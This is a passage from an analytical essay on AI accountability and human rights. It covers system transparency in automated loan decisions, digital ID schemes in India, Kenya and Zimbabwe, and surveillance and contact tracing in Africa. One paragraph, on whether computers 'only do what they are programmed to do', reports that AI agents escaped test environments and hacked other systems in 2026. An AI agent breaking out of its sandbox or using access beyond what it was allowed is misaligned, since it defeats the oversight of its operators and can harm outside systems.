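Even a company that wants to explain a decision may find it difficult to do so. Comninos and Konzett consider the usual term, "algorithmic transparency", misleading and inaccurate. They propose "system transparency" instead, meaning the ability to explain why software made a decision, whether or not it uses AI. The system includes the software in operation, the components it depends on, and the people who design, test and run it.

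In the loan example, the scoring formula might be sound, and the refusal could be due to an old debt that belongs to someone with a similar name, or to a cut-off that a manager raised last month. Publishing the formula would reveal neither cause. The CJEU's view that sending someone an algorithm does not explain the decision is close to the paper's point, but it is based on what the customer can understand rather than on the size of the system.

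Comninos and Konzett acknowledge the obstacles to challenging automated decisions, and Konzett's decades as a software engineer probably show most here. Most software runs as a black box, either because the owner keeps the code secret or because the code is hard to read. Access to the code is less useful if the engineers did not document it. Some banks and electricity grids depended on code up to 50 years old, in languages that a shrinking number of ageing engineers understood. Companies also build on components and platforms from outside suppliers, and they reward engineers for finishing quickly rather than for documenting their work clearly.

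The authors consider a public database that would record the chain of decisions in each component and use cryptography to prevent tampering, but somebody would have to pay to maintain it. The alternative is to investigate after a complaint by debugging the software or taking it apart, which requires less spending on technology but a lot of engineers' time. The authors do not decide who should pay, and they doubt that anyone will achieve full system transparency in practice. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment partly settles who pays, because the company that owes the explanation has to produce it.

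A record of decisions also suits traditional software better than modern AI. An engineer can trace each step of a program that refuses anyone with two missed payments, but a neural network's score may depend on millions of numbers that mean nothing individually. The Court suggested telling the customer how different data would have changed the result, which works for both kinds of software because it does not require examining the model's internal workings. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had developed this idea in a paper that *FABRICS* cites. With this method, though, an applicant may learn that a higher income would have got her the loan without learning whether the bank had a good reason to require it.

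### Three remedies

The authors' most practical remedy is to remove personal data before anyone processes it. They build on privacy by design, a principle Ann Cavoukian developed as Ontario's privacy commissioner, which holds that engineers should protect privacy from the start. To illustrate this, they designed a fictional camera with three modules, one to capture images, one to analyse them and one to encrypt and send the results. The camera removes identifying information before the data leaves it, and its operator sees only what the task requires.

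This would work for a camera that counts pedestrians, because a planner does not need to know who they are. It does little for the loan applicant, since a bank has to know whose application it is judging. Article 25 of the GDPR already requires privacy by design from organisations that decide how to use personal data. The April 2026 note from the Council of the EU would extend the duty to companies that process data on behalf of these organisations, which would help with the problem of outside suppliers.

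The second remedy is a set of warning signs for AI, modelled on the international symbols for physical hazards. The signs would show that an automated system was in use, whether it processed personal data, whether humans could explain its algorithms and where to find the privacy policy. This is useful because nobody can challenge a decision without knowing that a computer made it. But if every bank displays the sign, customers can't avoid automated systems by choosing another bank. The EU's AI Act has since required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious.

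The third idea is the most ambitious. Developers would attach to each system a machine-readable database of the laws in every relevant country, so that the software could check where data came from and how it may use that data. A computer can check a rule about where a company stores data or when it must delete it, but Article 22 is much harder to check. In 2018, anyone building such a database would have had to choose between the narrow and broad readings of the article, and lawyers argued about that choice for another five years.

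### Two claims about software

Comninos and Konzett write that software systems "cannot be just, only compliant", because justice is a human system made of human ideals. They are right that a program has no conscience and that a court cannot punish it. But people call a tax or a border unjust when they think it treats people unfairly, without supposing that it has intentions, and credit scores can be unjust in the same way.

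German law on scoring shows why legal compliance is too low a standard. According to the CJEU, it lets a company use a person's address to predict whether she will repay, provided that the address is not the only data used and the company tells her beforehand. A scoring system could comply with this provision and still give a reliable borrower a lower score because of her neighbours. Other rules, including those on discrimination, might catch some such cases, but it is reasonable to ask whether the remaining cases are just. The authors seem to accept in practice that compliance is not enough, since they later ask engineers to keep harmful and discriminatory human biases out of their systems.

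They also claim that computers "only do what they have been programmed to do", though they add that an AI system's decisions depend on its rules and its data. Even with that qualification, the claim was a poor description of machine learning in 2018. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs score well on examples, but they don't write the rule the model ends up following. Amazon's recruiting software learned to prefer men because most of the past applications it was trained on came from men, though its engineers had not instructed it to do so.

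The claim is even harder to defend for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by choosing their own steps. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. That December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. The claim is true of these agents only in the sense that they were running their programs, which is true of anything a computer does and doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

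Comninos and Konzett mainly wanted to keep responsibility with people, and that part of their argument still holds. Someone can be responsible for harm they did not intend, just as a dog's owner is often liable for a bite without having trained the dog to bite. Comninos and Konzett also noted that the systems of 2018 mostly gave recommendations to people, who then made the decisions, and warned that this layer of human decision-making might not grow as fast as the technology. A clerk who clicks "refuse" without opening the file is a small example of their concern.

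## Discrimination, surveillance and a say in the rules

Many people in poorer countries have no official record at all, unlike a refused borrower, who can at least ask to see her file. Much of the 2019 GISWatch chapter is about what can happen when a state tries to create records for them. Comninos wrote the chapter with Emily Shobana Muller, a machine-learning researcher, and Grace Mutung'u, a Kenyan lawyer.

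The chapter goes through the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals in turn and sets possible uses of AI beside possible harms. For example, AI could help lenders judge people with no credit history. But in Poland, according to a country report that GISWatch cites, algorithms for calculating social benefits have discriminated against mothers, disabled people and rural residents. The chapter also describes how aid donors, who used to depend on national surveys, increasingly turn to companies for data from phones and social media. People without phones do not appear in that data, while people who own several SIM cards to save money may appear more than once. A donor who maps poverty from phone records could therefore miss the poorest households.

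### Identity schemes that include and exclude

A digital ID scheme links each person to a database record, often through fingerprints or a face image. There is a strong case for such schemes, because without ID it is hard to enrol a child in school, find a job or claim a benefit. According to World Bank figures in the chapter, almost 40% of people over 15 in low-income countries had no ID, and the poorest were the least likely to have one.

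India's Aadhaar scheme gives residents a number tied to their biometric and personal details. Someone collecting subsidised grain for their family typically gives the number and presses a finger to a shop scanner, which checks the print against a central database. If the scanner cannot match a labourer's worn fingertips, or the connection fails, the family may not get the food. The chapter cites the researcher Silvia Masiero on this risk. She also objected that enrolment is hardly a free choice when welfare depends on it.

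Later evidence supports her. In 2020, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar reported a large randomised trial in the state of Jharkhand. Requiring fingerprints at ration shops there did not by itself reduce fraud, and it cut benefits by about a tenth for people who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their rations.

In the north-eastern state of Assam, officials were compiling a separate list, the National Register of Citizens. To be included, people had to show that they or an ancestor had been on an electoral roll before 1971. The chapter warns that this could exclude over 1.9 million people from citizenship, and so from Aadhaar and welfare. GISWatch overstates the legal link by describing Aadhaar as available only to people on the register. India's Aadhaar Act of 2016 makes eligibility depend on residence, and most of the country has no such register. But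 the concern about Assam was justified, because officials there froze the biometric records of about 2.7 million people who had gone through the register's claims process, including many whom the final list accepted. For years these people struggled to get Aadhaar numbers.

Kenya's scheme was called Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number". A 2019 bill provided for a central database, a unique number for each person and a card that people would need to use public services. The government wanted to collect fingerprints, iris patterns and the shape of people's earlobes. It also planned to collect DNA and GPS coordinates, but the High Court temporarily blocked this and suspended the compulsory use of the card.

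According to the chapter, the Nubian, Shona and Makonde communities historically lived in areas that became borders under colonial rule, and officials put them through long vetting before issuing identity documents. People still waiting for those documents could not easily join Huduma Namba, which required them. The scheme also recorded ethnicity, which worried many Kenyans because of the country's recent history of ethnic violence.

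### Data protection first, "where possible"

The authors want governments to roll out digital ID with privacy in mind and, "where possible", only after formalising their data protection rules. "Where possible" is a large qualification, because a government in a hurry can claim that it could not wait.

Kenya's judges were stricter. In January 2020, in a case brought by the Nubian Rights Forum and others, the High Court allowed Huduma Namba to continue only if the government first adopted a comprehensive regulatory framework. It also ruled out collecting DNA and GPS data, as intrusive and unnecessary. Parliament had passed a Data Protection Act two months before, but the government then began issuing cards without the impact assessment that the Act requires. In October 2021 another High Court judge declared the roll-out invalid and ordered the government to do the assessment first. This is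 close to what Comninos recommended in Cape Town. The judges relied on the constitution and a general data protection law, so neither ruling required an AI policy. A later government replaced Huduma Namba with a scheme called Maisha Namba, which campaigners also challenged in court.

India, by contrast, issued the first Aadhaar numbers in 2010, six years before it passed the Aadhaar Act. The chapter's remark that little law governed the scheme comes from a 2015 article and was out of date by 2019. In September 2018 the Supreme Court had upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare but struck down a provision that let private companies rely on it. India passed a general data protection law only in 2023. The government issued the rules for that law in November 2025, by which time more than a billion people had enrolled in Aadhaar, and gave organisations 18 months to meet most of their duties.

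Data protection also does little for people who cannot enrol. A Nubian applicant stuck in vetting has no record to protect, and needs officials to treat her like other citizens. In February 2025 President William Ruto ordered an end to the extra vetting of ID applicants from Kenya's border counties, which a data protection authority could hardly have done. A human rights framework is broad enough to cover her case, because it includes the right to equality. But the remedy in the chapter's conclusion is narrower than the problem the chapter describes.

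### Zimbabwe's faces

In Zimbabwe, the main concern was who else would get the data. The chapter says that under an agreement with China, Zimbabwe shared its national ID database with a Chinese company to train face recognition software. The company was CloudWalk, and the deal dates from 2018.

It is unclear whether the government ever handed over the database. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported in May 2018 that CloudWalk was still waiting for it and was training its software on data it had collected itself. The Engine Room's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe*, based on fieldwork in 2019, reports that the government had realised what the data was worth and wanted a better deal, and that CloudWalk's rival Hikvision then made an offer. But in January 2023 Global Voices described CloudWalk as already harvesting the data.

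The media freedom group MISA Zimbabwe (2018) pointed out that no law regulated the transfer of Zimbabweans' data to other countries. Public bodies could collect personal information for national security and policing, but the group questioned whether this power allowed them to give people's facial data to a private company abroad.

The case also shows why a guideline about bias is not enough. Face recognition often makes more mistakes with Black faces when developers have trained it mostly on white ones, so a Zimbabwean database could make it fairer in that sense. It would also make the software better at picking an opposition supporter out of a Harare crowd. A developer could cite the deal as progress on fairness without answering the questions a human rights lawyer would ask about which law authorised it and whether anyone had consented.

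In *Zimbabwe's Vision 2030 clouds Big Brother technology*, Ngwenya (2021) described how the Cabinet approved a private partner for a national biometric database in May 2021, with almost no public scrutiny of who the partner was. The existing identity registry already supported voter, vehicle and SIM card registration. Ngwenya also acknowledged that digital ID had helped the state find "ghost" employees who were inflating the public wage bill. The article was part of a study of digital ID in ten African countries by Research ICT Africa and local partners. The study used a legal framework first applied to India's scheme.

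### Contact tracing in South Africa

Less than a month after Comninos's talk, South Africa had its own surveillance database. Regulations issued in April 2020 let the health department obtain from phone companies the locations of people who had COVID-19, or whom it reasonably suspected of having it, and of their contacts. The department did not need these people's consent.

Comninos produced Research ICT Africa's podcast *The debate on contact tracing and human rights* that May and was one of its four guests. The podcast's notes list several legal questions.

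The guests discussed who should supervise the tracing. Data protection regulators did this in many richer countries, but South Africa appointed Kate O'Regan, a retired Constitutional Court judge. The guests also discussed why the Information Regulator had no part in managing the tracing. A likely reason is that most of its powers were not yet in force. They then compared the tracing rules with the country's interception law, which normally requires a judge's approval before the state listens in. Under the tracing rules, O'Regan received reports and could recommend changes. Finally, they discussed how the rules fitted the Bill of Rights, under which the state would have to show that the tracking was proportionate.

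COVID Alert, a South African app built on a protocol from Google and Apple, offered an alternative within months. Comninos interviewed the computer scientist David Johnson about it in a later episode. Phones running the app exchange random codes over Bluetooth, and each phone itself checks whether it has been near the phone of someone who later tested positive, so the state doesn't need a central record of people's movements. The African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms paper *Privacy and the pandemic*, by a guest on the earlier episode, says this decentralised design makes some allowance for privacy, but adds that phone makers have imperfect privacy records.

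The app made it harder to argue that the state needed to do its own tracking. But it helped only people with a suitable smartphone, and the episode covered such barriers to access.

### Cameras across the continent

The tracing rules were temporary, but African governments have since spent heavily on permanent camera networks. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published a report on 11 countries whose governments had together spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built "smart city" surveillance. Nigeria had spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million, according to IPS's *AI* (2026), an interview with the report's co-editor, Wairagala Wakabi. Suppliers typically sell cameras, software and training as a package, often with loans from Chinese state-linked banks.

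Wakabi said there was no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced crime or terrorism in any of the 11 countries. In Uganda and Zimbabwe, the authorities were using the systems to identify and monitor protesters and government critics. None of the 11 had a legal framework that could balance security against human rights. A state has to justify using such cameras, and the lack of evidence that they work weakens its case, though it does not prove that they fail.

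Mutuma (2025), in *Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa*, is more favourable to the technology. Mutuma, a law lecturer in Nairobi, counts at least 14 African states with smart policing or safe city projects, including South Africa. He thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks if governments deal with the risks, but also finds that African states have generally done poorly at meeting their human rights obligations.

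One of Mutuma's main examples of AI surveillance is weaker than it looks, because it largely involves spying that does not require AI. The article cites a 2019 report that Huawei technicians helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. The Wall Street Journal's original story, which Huawei disputed, was largely about officials breaking into phones and intercepting messages. The right to privacy covers that kind of spying, but a statute limited to AI could miss it, which is a point in favour of Comninos's preference for general law.

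General laws can still leave gaps. Zimbabwe passed a Cyber and Data Protection Act in 2021, but Msonza (2025), in *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025*, found that it has no explicit provisions on automated decisions, explanations or audits of algorithms. Meanwhile, Harare's smart city programme includes cameras with face recognition. Msonza recommends compulsory human rights assessments for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body. These measures would add AI-specific rules to the general ones.

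### Surveillance and free expression

Cameras can discourage people from speaking even when no speech is banned, which lawyers call a chilling effect. If the police can identify everyone at a march from recordings, some people will stay at home because they fear arrest weeks later. Wakabi said that activists and journalists in the countries studied had become less willing to attend protests, and Mutuma warns that people under constant watch may hide their real opinions and adopt safer ones.

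It is hard to measure how much of this is due to AI. Msonza reports frequent self-censorship in Zimbabwe, but the country also shut down the internet in January 2019 and has a long record of repression, so people already had reason to be careful before the cameras were installed. The study relies partly on interviews with nine people, and most of those Msonza approached did not feel confident speaking about AI. Evidence from elsewhere on online surveillance is firmer. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance.

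The chilling effect of surveillance is also hard to challenge in court, because a person who kept quiet has little evidence to show a judge. But South African journalists successfully challenged the country's interception law. After the state tapped the phone of Sam Sole, an investigative reporter, his organisation, amaBhungane, took the law to court. In February 2021 the Constitutional Court found it unconstitutional, partly because it never required the state to tell people afterwards that it had spied on them, and partly because it lacked special safeguards for journalists and lawyers. The COVID-19 tracing rules, though far-reaching, had already required the state to notify people.

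Comninos makes no statement of his own on AI and freedom of expression in the summary of his talk, the GISWatch chapter or the notes to his podcasts. The closest he comes is his discussion with Cannataci of privacy as an "enabling right". His 2012 paper on internet companies was about expression, but the threat it described was the quiet removal of posts, not surveillance.

### Who gets a say

Many of these schemes began with little public debate, and the chapter called for the people most affected to take part "from the beginning". The IGF group that Comninos co-coordinated in 2019 attempted broad participation on a modest scale. It followed the multistakeholder model, in which governments, companies, engineers, researchers and civil society all contribute.

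Anyone could join the group's mailing list and online meetings, or answer a public survey. The seven panellists at its session in Berlin that November included a Mozambican regulator, a European Commission official, a business executive and a campaigner from Coding Rights. Digital Watch lists the session as half an hour long. The group's resulting report quotes a passage from *FABRICS*.

The report's central idea is "correct (and justified) trust". People who trust a technology too little miss its benefits. For example, villagers who ignore a reliable flood alarm may drown. Too much trust leads people to take risks they do not know about, and patients who trust a careless health app may lose control of their records. Several survey respondents disliked the definition. One thought it lacked an ethical component, and another preferred "informed and controlled" trust, in which users learn where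 their data goes and can opt out.

The second objection has some merit. The Internet Governance Forum report treats security, privacy and ethics as things for policymakers to balance, so a person under surveillance learns very little from it about what the state may not do to her. It also suggests that privacy laws such as the GDPR could make data less accurate or representative, a concern that is in tension with the chapter's call for data protection before roll-out.

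The group also sketched a tentative hierarchy of trust, under a heading that ends in a question mark. It lists human rights first, then privacy, choice, freedom from bias, compliance with national law, security, accountability, reliability and availability. Being listed first does not mean that human rights take priority, because the group compared the list to Maslow's pyramid of needs, in which the lower levels support the higher ones. On that reading, people would need to find a system available and reliable before they could fully trust it to respect their rights. This makes sense for a banking app, but a face recognition network that never breaks down may threaten rights more than one that often does. The list also separates human rights from national law, whereas Comninos valued South Africa's rights framework because it was already law.

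The report is bolder on surveillance, where it suggests discussing bans on systems that governments use to control and repress citizens, by analogy with the prohibitions on chemical and biological weapons. It adds that people under repressive governments may be unable to opt out or to go to court when someone violates their rights. This is an important limit on any argument from human rights law, because a right to sue protects people little where judges are not independent. The bans would target a purpose, so they are compatible with the group's 2018 advice against laws written for one specific type of technology.

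The forum looks much like what Comninos criticised in Cape Town two months after the report came out. Its recommendations are voluntary, and companies help write them. Companies can also pay staff to follow a mailing list for months, which a Kenyan farmer or a small charity usually cannot do.

The best reply is that public discussion can inform binding rules without replacing them. An engineer may know that a fingerprint reader often fails on worn hands, and a ration-card holder knows what happens at the shop when it does. Legislators need to hear from both, and the company that supplies the readers has useful knowledge too. It becomes a problem when a government treats the discussion as a substitute for a law, or lets the supplier decide what the law should require. On this view, Comninos could coordinate the group and still object to voluntary, company-led policy without contradicting himself,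 though he is not on record as making this argument.

Public participation can also be a legal duty, as in South Africa, where the Constitution requires Parliament to facilitate public involvement in making laws. In *Doctors for Life* (2006), the Constitutional Court struck down two health statutes because Parliament's upper house had not properly involved the public. People have no similar remedy if a government ignores them after an IGF meeting.

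The panel in Berlin included no one from Kenya's Nubian community. In January 2020, the month the IGF group published its report, the Nubian Rights Forum obtained the High Court ruling that set conditions on Huduma Namba.
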